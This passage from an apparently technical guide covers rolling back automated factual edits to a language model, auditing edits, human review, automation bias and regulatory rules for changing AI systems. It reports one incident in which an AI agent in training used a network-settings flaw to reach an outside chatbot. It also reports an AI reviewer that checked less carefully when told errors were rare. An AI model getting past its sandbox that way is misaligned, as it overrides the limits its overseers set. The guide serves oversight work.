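In the main test, the researchers made 100 edits and reversed 50 of them together. They measured how often the next token matched the original model's for reversed facts and the edited model's for kept facts. The table gives the results for Llama 3, averaged over two runs, alongside those of a simpler method that uses AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back towards the same rough reference.

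| Editor and test set | Reversed facts, before reversal | Reversed facts, spectral method | Kept facts, spectral method | Reversed facts, editing back | Kept facts, editing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 28% | 76% | 84% | 76% | 91% |
| ROME, ZsRE | 3% | 73% | 87% | 61% | 86% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 21% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 77% |
| MEMIT, ZsRE | 3% | 47% | 49% | 38% | 47% |
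| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 26% | 50% | 57% | 51% | 79% |
| AlphaEdit, ZsRE | 5% | 41% | 49% | 40% | 46% |

The spectral method works fairly well on ROME edits, which change one layer. With MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which spread each edit over several layers, it fails to reverse about half of the chosen facts and disturbs about half of the others. Results were better on some other models, such as Mistral 7B, where agreement for ROME edits from ZsRE was 95% on reversed facts and 93% on kept ones.

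Longer runs of edits are harder to reverse. After 1,000 MEMIT edits from ZsRE, reversing 50 facts in Llama 3 gave 2% agreement on the reversed facts and 38% on the kept ones. For a single fact, editing back is often the better choice. In one comparison on ZsRE with Llama 3, editing back with a version of ROME that accounts for earlier edits restored 77% of facts and kept 99% of the others, while the spectral method restored 68% and kept 89%.

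These methods are useful for repairing a model that comes without records of its edits. A ledger is still worth keeping in a loop, because storing a few hundred kilobytes per edit allows much cleaner removal.

### What a ledger entry should hold

| Field | Contents for the Orrin edit | Use in a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Orrin Marine, chief executive, Whitlock → Ferrer, from March | Finding related edits |
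| Evidence | The announcement, its address, the retrieval date and a saved copy | Checking the source again |
| Model versions | Hashes of the incumbent and the candidate | Confirming that a restored model is the right one |
| Change | The key and gap for each layer, or the LoRA file and its key | Removing the edit |
| Training record | The text and its author, example order, seeds, learning rates, software and hardware | Replaying other edits exactly |
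| Tests | Questions, answers, scores, verifier versions and error budget spent | Finding other edits that a faulty verifier passed |
| Dependencies | Later edits that mention Ferrer or use text from the edited model | Reviewing them together |
| Status | In use, replaced or rolled back, with the date and reason | Stopping the loop from making the same mistake again |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. A hash reveals accidental damage, but not tampering by someone who can replace both the file and its hash. The loop should therefore keep the hashes in the protected layer, along with the tests and budget records.

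The status field records the rollback because the hoax may still be online. Without that record, next month's search could find the same announcement and produce the same edit request.

### When to roll back

A loop should consider a rollback when:

- a source withdraws its claim or proves unreliable;
- an audit finds that the new answer was already wrong when the loop committed it;
- a verifier turns out to be faulty, in which case every edit that relied on it needs another test;
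- the edit makes the model help with a harmful request that it used to refuse;
- tests trace damage elsewhere in the model to the edit;
- somebody asks the operator to erase personal information that the edit added.

Software can detect several of these conditions, but people have to decide who may order the rollback. In the last case, removing the edit may not satisfy the law. X cites the right to erasure in European data protection law as a motive for exact deletion, but doesn't claim that the method complies with it.

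An outdated fact needs a new edit rather than a rollback. If Ferrer had really run Orrin and then left, a rollback would restore Whitlock, whose term ended even earlier.

Damage that appears only in a pooled score is harder to trace. If the score has dropped over the last hundred edits, the loop can rebuild the model with half of them and test it, then keep halving whichever group contains the damage. If a single edit caused the drop, about seven rebuilds will find it. If many edits each did a little damage, both halves will lower the score, and the loop should instead restore the last good checkpoint and add the edits back in small groups.

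### Checking that the rollback worked

A rollback produces a new candidate, which has to pass the gate like any other. Before testing it, the loop should correct its test questions. If the regular replay still has "Ferrer" as the correct answer, it will count a successful rollback as a lost edit. Until the candidate passes, the operator can put a correction in the retrieval store or have the model decline questions about Orrin's chief executive.

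The best way to check a rollback is to compare the rolled-back model with one rebuilt from the original weights with every edit except the bad one. If the rollback method is supposed to be exact, software can compare the two sets of weights directly, allowing only for rounding. Otherwise, it should give both models the same questions and compare their answers.

After an edit is undone, the model may name a third person, so checking that it no longer names Ferrer isn't enough. The strongest removal also isn't always the best. In the two-edit example, subtraction leaves an output of 0.1 for the removed key, while the correct solution leaves 0.33 because the second edit legitimately affects that key. Subtraction would score better on a test that measured only the removed fact.

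The questions should include the exact wording the loop used to make the edit. Jiang and colleagues trained their reversal on rewordings of the editing prompts. For ROME edits from CounterFact on Llama 3, agreement with the original model was 76% on those rewordings but only 46% on the editing prompts themselves.

The loop should also replay the later edits, starting with those whose keys are most similar to the removed edit's key. Most of these will concern other facts about Orrin Marine, and the ledger already contains the keys needed to find them.

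### What rollback can't recover

Rollback doesn't change answers that the model has already given. Between March and June, users may have written to Ferrer, quoted him or made decisions about Orrin because of what the model told them. If the operator keeps logs, it can use software to find the answers that named him and warn the people who received them. Pages that users wrote from those answers may remain online, and the system may later treat them as evidence.

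Later edits can also build on the error. If the edit about Orrin's chief executive studying in Lisbon came from the same hoax, removing only the Ferrer edit could leave the model with the false claim that Whitlock studied in Lisbon, which was in neither the original model nor the hoax. The loop has to review the two edits together, which it can do only if the ledger records that one depends on the other.

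Removing an edit from a model doesn't remove its influence from other models trained on the edited model's output, such as a proposer, a judge or a smaller model. The operator also can't remove the edit from copies that users have downloaded.

A false commit still counts against the error budget after the loop has removed it. The forty later edits passed their tests on a model that contained the Ferrer edit, so those scores don't show how well they work without it.

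## What people must still decide and review

A test can show whether the edited model names Luis Ferrer as chief executive of Orrin Marine, but not whether the company's announcement was a good enough reason to make the edit, or how much damage to the model's other answers would be acceptable. The operator has to settle such questions beforehand, because the automated checks depend on the answers.

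Several decisions of this kind come up in any loop:

- People choose which sources the loop may trust. Software can record how often each source later proved wrong, but it can't decide what error rate is acceptable.
- People rule on contested facts. If two factions of Orrin's board each appoint a chief executive, a checker can report the conflict. Someone still has to decide whether the model should name one of them, describe the dispute or decline to answer.
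- People set the tolerances and the error budget. A formula gives the number of questions that would rule out a loss of 0.1 points, but not whether 0.1 points is too much to lose.
- People approve any change to a verifier, because a faulty one can pass any number of bad edits. Before approving a new version, they can run it and the old one on a few hundred past edits with known outcomes, then read the cases where the two disagree.
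- People hold the power to stop the loop and restore an earlier model.

Automated checks can settle most of what remains. If an approved register and the company's announcement both name Ferrer, and the candidate correction passes the gate, human review adds little.

### Reviewing every edit or none

An operator could still have someone approve every edit. The main argument for this is that an automated loop can repeat one mistake hundreds of times. Suppose a company register lists the date each company filed its paperwork, and the loop reads it as the date the new chief executive took over. The loop writes 600 wrong dates, and all pass the gate because the verifier reads the same column. A person who opened a few filings would probably notice the error.

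The argument against human review is that people are slow and often wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people from an online pool to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes of five or six people 80.6%, and an AI checker that searched the web 87.7%.

The raters judged about 25 sentences an hour, so reading 10,000 edits once would take about 400 hours. If 5% of those edits were bad, and reviewers were 75% accurate on both good and bad edits, they would pass 125 of the 500 bad edits and block 2,375 of the 9,500 good ones. Reviewers who know the subject and have the primary source should do better.

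People and the AI checker did best together. Jain and colleagues ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They accepted its verdict when that share was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's votes there raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also saw the web pages and quotations that the checker had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

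A loop could send its least certain edits to people in the same way, but someone would still have to audit the rest. The published figures imply that the checker made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences that no person saw. Those 125 were about three quarters of the errors that remained in the best combination.

The amount of review a system needs is hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To meet a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

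### Reviewers who stop looking

Reviewers may check less carefully as they get used to a system. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from AI agents in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes fell.

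Yu, Jia and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust, but they didn't measure code quality, so they can't rule out that the agents improved. The drop in comments is also weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises how automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, leads people to follow wrong advice and miss problems that the system didn't flag. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. Sceptics caught errors more reliably than people who favoured automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that participants were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. A review page should therefore make rejecting an edit as easy as approving it.

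The page should also show what the edit does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about AI agents that work with files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not its effect. A request that showed only the name of a LoRA file would have the same problem, so the reviewer needs the announcement and a list of the answers that changed.

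A reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that they have checked properly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

An operator can test whether review is more than a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or alter a proposal. It also suggests inserting deliberately wrong proposals, which software blocks before they take effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends planting errors, as well as moving reviewers between tasks to prevent fatigue. *Trusting the Tool* draws another remedy from earlier research, which is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation.

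Replacing the reviewers with another model doesn't remove the problem. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI reviewer checked short business briefs for wrong figures. When Lijo told it that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

### What a clean audit proves

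Suppose the loop has committed 10,000 edits. Auditors pick 300 at random, check each against a primary source and find none bad. If a share q of all the edits were bad, the chance of such a clean sample would be about (1 − q)³⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the audit rules out any q that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is where

(1 − q)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

Under the 1% limit mentioned earlier, up to 100 of the 10,000 edits may still be bad. Showing that the rate of bad edits is below q takes about 3/q checks that find no bad edits.

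The limit assumes that auditors never miss a bad edit. If they catch only three quarters of the bad edits they review, the limit rises to 0.0099/0.75, or about 1.3%. The operator can estimate this catch rate by planting errors. If auditors who miss nothing find one bad edit among the 300, the limit is about 1.6%. They should then also look for other edits that relied on the same source or the same faulty check.

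Auditors can reliably find widespread mistakes by checking a random sample. If 600 of the 10,000 edits contain a wrong date, a sample of 300 will include about 18 of them, and the chance of including none is about one in a hundred million. The auditors will find the mistake as long as they check dates as well as names.

Random audits are much worse at finding rare mistakes than common ones, and the rare ones may be the most dangerous. Suppose 200 of 10,000 edits concern doses of medicines. A random sample of 300 edits will include about six of them. Even if all six are correct, up to 39% of the dose edits could still be bad (at 95% confidence). If 20 of the 200 were bad, the audit would have a 54% chance of missing all of them.

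Dose edits therefore need their own sample. Sampling saves little work in a group this small, because reviewers would have to check 155 of the 200 edits and find no errors to be 95% confident that at most one of the 200 is bad. Checking all 200 at five minutes each takes about 17 hours.

Lijo also gives a rule for when people can stop checking a category altogether. Suppose an error takes κ minutes on average to find, R minutes to repair once someone finds it, and c minutes to deal with if it slips through. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ and then saves c − R minutes. Checking is worth the time only if the expected saving is more than the minute it takes:

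q > κ / (c − R)

With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 0.85%, and it takes 352 clean checks to show that the error rate is below that. The audit of 300 edits is slightly too small. If an undetected error does ten times as much harm, the threshold drops to about 0.08% and the number of clean checks needed rises to about 3,600. A loop with 200 dose edits can't supply that many, so people should keep checking every dose edit.

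### Why the editor's own reasons are weak evidence

Reading the proposer's explanation of an edit could save a reviewer time, but the same model wrote both, and it can write an equally fluent explanation for a wrong edit as for a right one. If the proposer relied on a hoax, its explanation will too. An explanation may even contradict the edit, as one did in Self-WSP's best run.

In experiments by Jain and colleagues, people who saw an AI checker's reasoning and verdict were less accurate than unaided raters on the sentences that the checker got wrong. People who saw only its search results and quotations were more accurate than unaided raters when the checker was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and about as accurate when it was wrong.

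This benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set. On the sentences reserved for people, quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy. An operator should therefore repeat such a comparison periodically with the loop's own reviewers.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that a language model's explanations helped people judge AI answers faster, but that people were worse at detecting the AI's errors when they had the explanations.

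An explanation is useful when it points to something a reviewer can easily check. A reviewer can confirm "the second paragraph of the announcement names Ferrer" in a few seconds, but might need an hour to confirm "several reliable sources agree".

### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators have had to decide how to approve products that keep changing. In the United States and the European Union, they can assess a range of changes in advance, so the maker doesn't need approval for each one.

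The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some changes to medical devices that use AI before they are made, through predetermined change control plans. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan when the maker applies to market the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again, though Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new application. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the FDA's guidance isn't legally enforceable.

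A loop's gate and rollback procedure would fit easily into such a plan, but the modifications would be harder to describe. "Update a listed medicine's dose when a named authority changes it" is specific enough to assess, but "correct whatever is wrong" probably isn't. The guidance covers only medical devices, so it could apply to a dosing assistant but not to a model that answers questions about Orrin.

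The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring and credit scoring as well as safety components of regulated products. These systems must go through a conformity assessment to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes from learning after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. According to Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, a system whose intended purpose changes should be considered a new system.

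A provider can specify in advance the kinds of fact that the loop may edit, the sources, the tests and the largest acceptable loss elsewhere, though it can't know that Ferrer will replace Whitlock. It is uncertain whether that would count as determining the changes in advance. The argument that it does would be much weaker for a loop that may edit anything or change its own gate.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. For a self-correcting model, this would include the risk that it uses its own earlier text as a source. Accepting only primary sources would be one way to reduce that risk.

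None of these high-risk provisions applies yet. The EU postponed them through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most of the technical standards are also unfinished. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so their developers may already have other duties. Articles 15(4) and 43(4) would affect the Orrin loop only if its model were part of a high-risk system.

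### Review before wider use

Some companies also set rules for themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the handling of the company's most advanced models into three stages, which are research, use by staff and public release. A model needs a safety review of both itself and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An internal safety group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

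This requirement binds only OpenAI and covers moves between stages, not single edits. Another operator could still adopt the idea. The loop would commit edits to a copy that no user sees and rebuild that copy after every thousand edits. People would use audit results to review each rebuilt model before staff use it, and again before its public release. Those two decisions per thousand edits would be far more frequent than the human review every couple of years that Feng and colleagues suggested for medical software.

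The drawback is that a correction that passes the automated checks in March might not reach users until April, though a retrieval store could supply Ferrer's name in the meantime.

Someone also has to be ready to stop the loop between reviews. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. The decision to intervene may still be slow. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a flaw in network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. A loop's operator should name a person on duty who may halt commits on suspicion alone.

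### Dividing the duties by risk

The table is one way to divide the work.

| Kind of decision | Example | What the loop does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and checkable | A new chief executive, named in an official register | Commits the edit if it passes the gate | Audit a random sample |
| Unclear evidence | An announcement with no register entry | Gathers sources and leaves the weights unchanged | Decide from the sources before seeing the proposer's verdict |
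| High stakes | A medicine dose, or a claim that a living person committed a crime | Prepares the edit and its test results | Check every edit against the primary source, with two people deciding separately |
| Contested | Two rival chief executives | Records the dispute | Decide how the model should answer |
| Control of the loop | A new source, tolerance, error budget or verifier | May suggest a change but can't make it | Approve the change and record why |
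| Emergency | A collapse alarm or a withdrawn source | Pauses commits | Choose what to restore and when to restart |

The proposer shouldn't decide which row an edit belongs to, because a dose that it labelled routine would skip review. People can list the relations that count as routine, such as the head of a registered company, and send everything else to a reviewer. They can add a relation to the list after enough clean checks, and should remove it if an audit finds a repeated mistake. They should restart the count of clean checks when they adopt a new version of the proposer or verifier, because the earlier checks are weak evidence of how the new version will perform.
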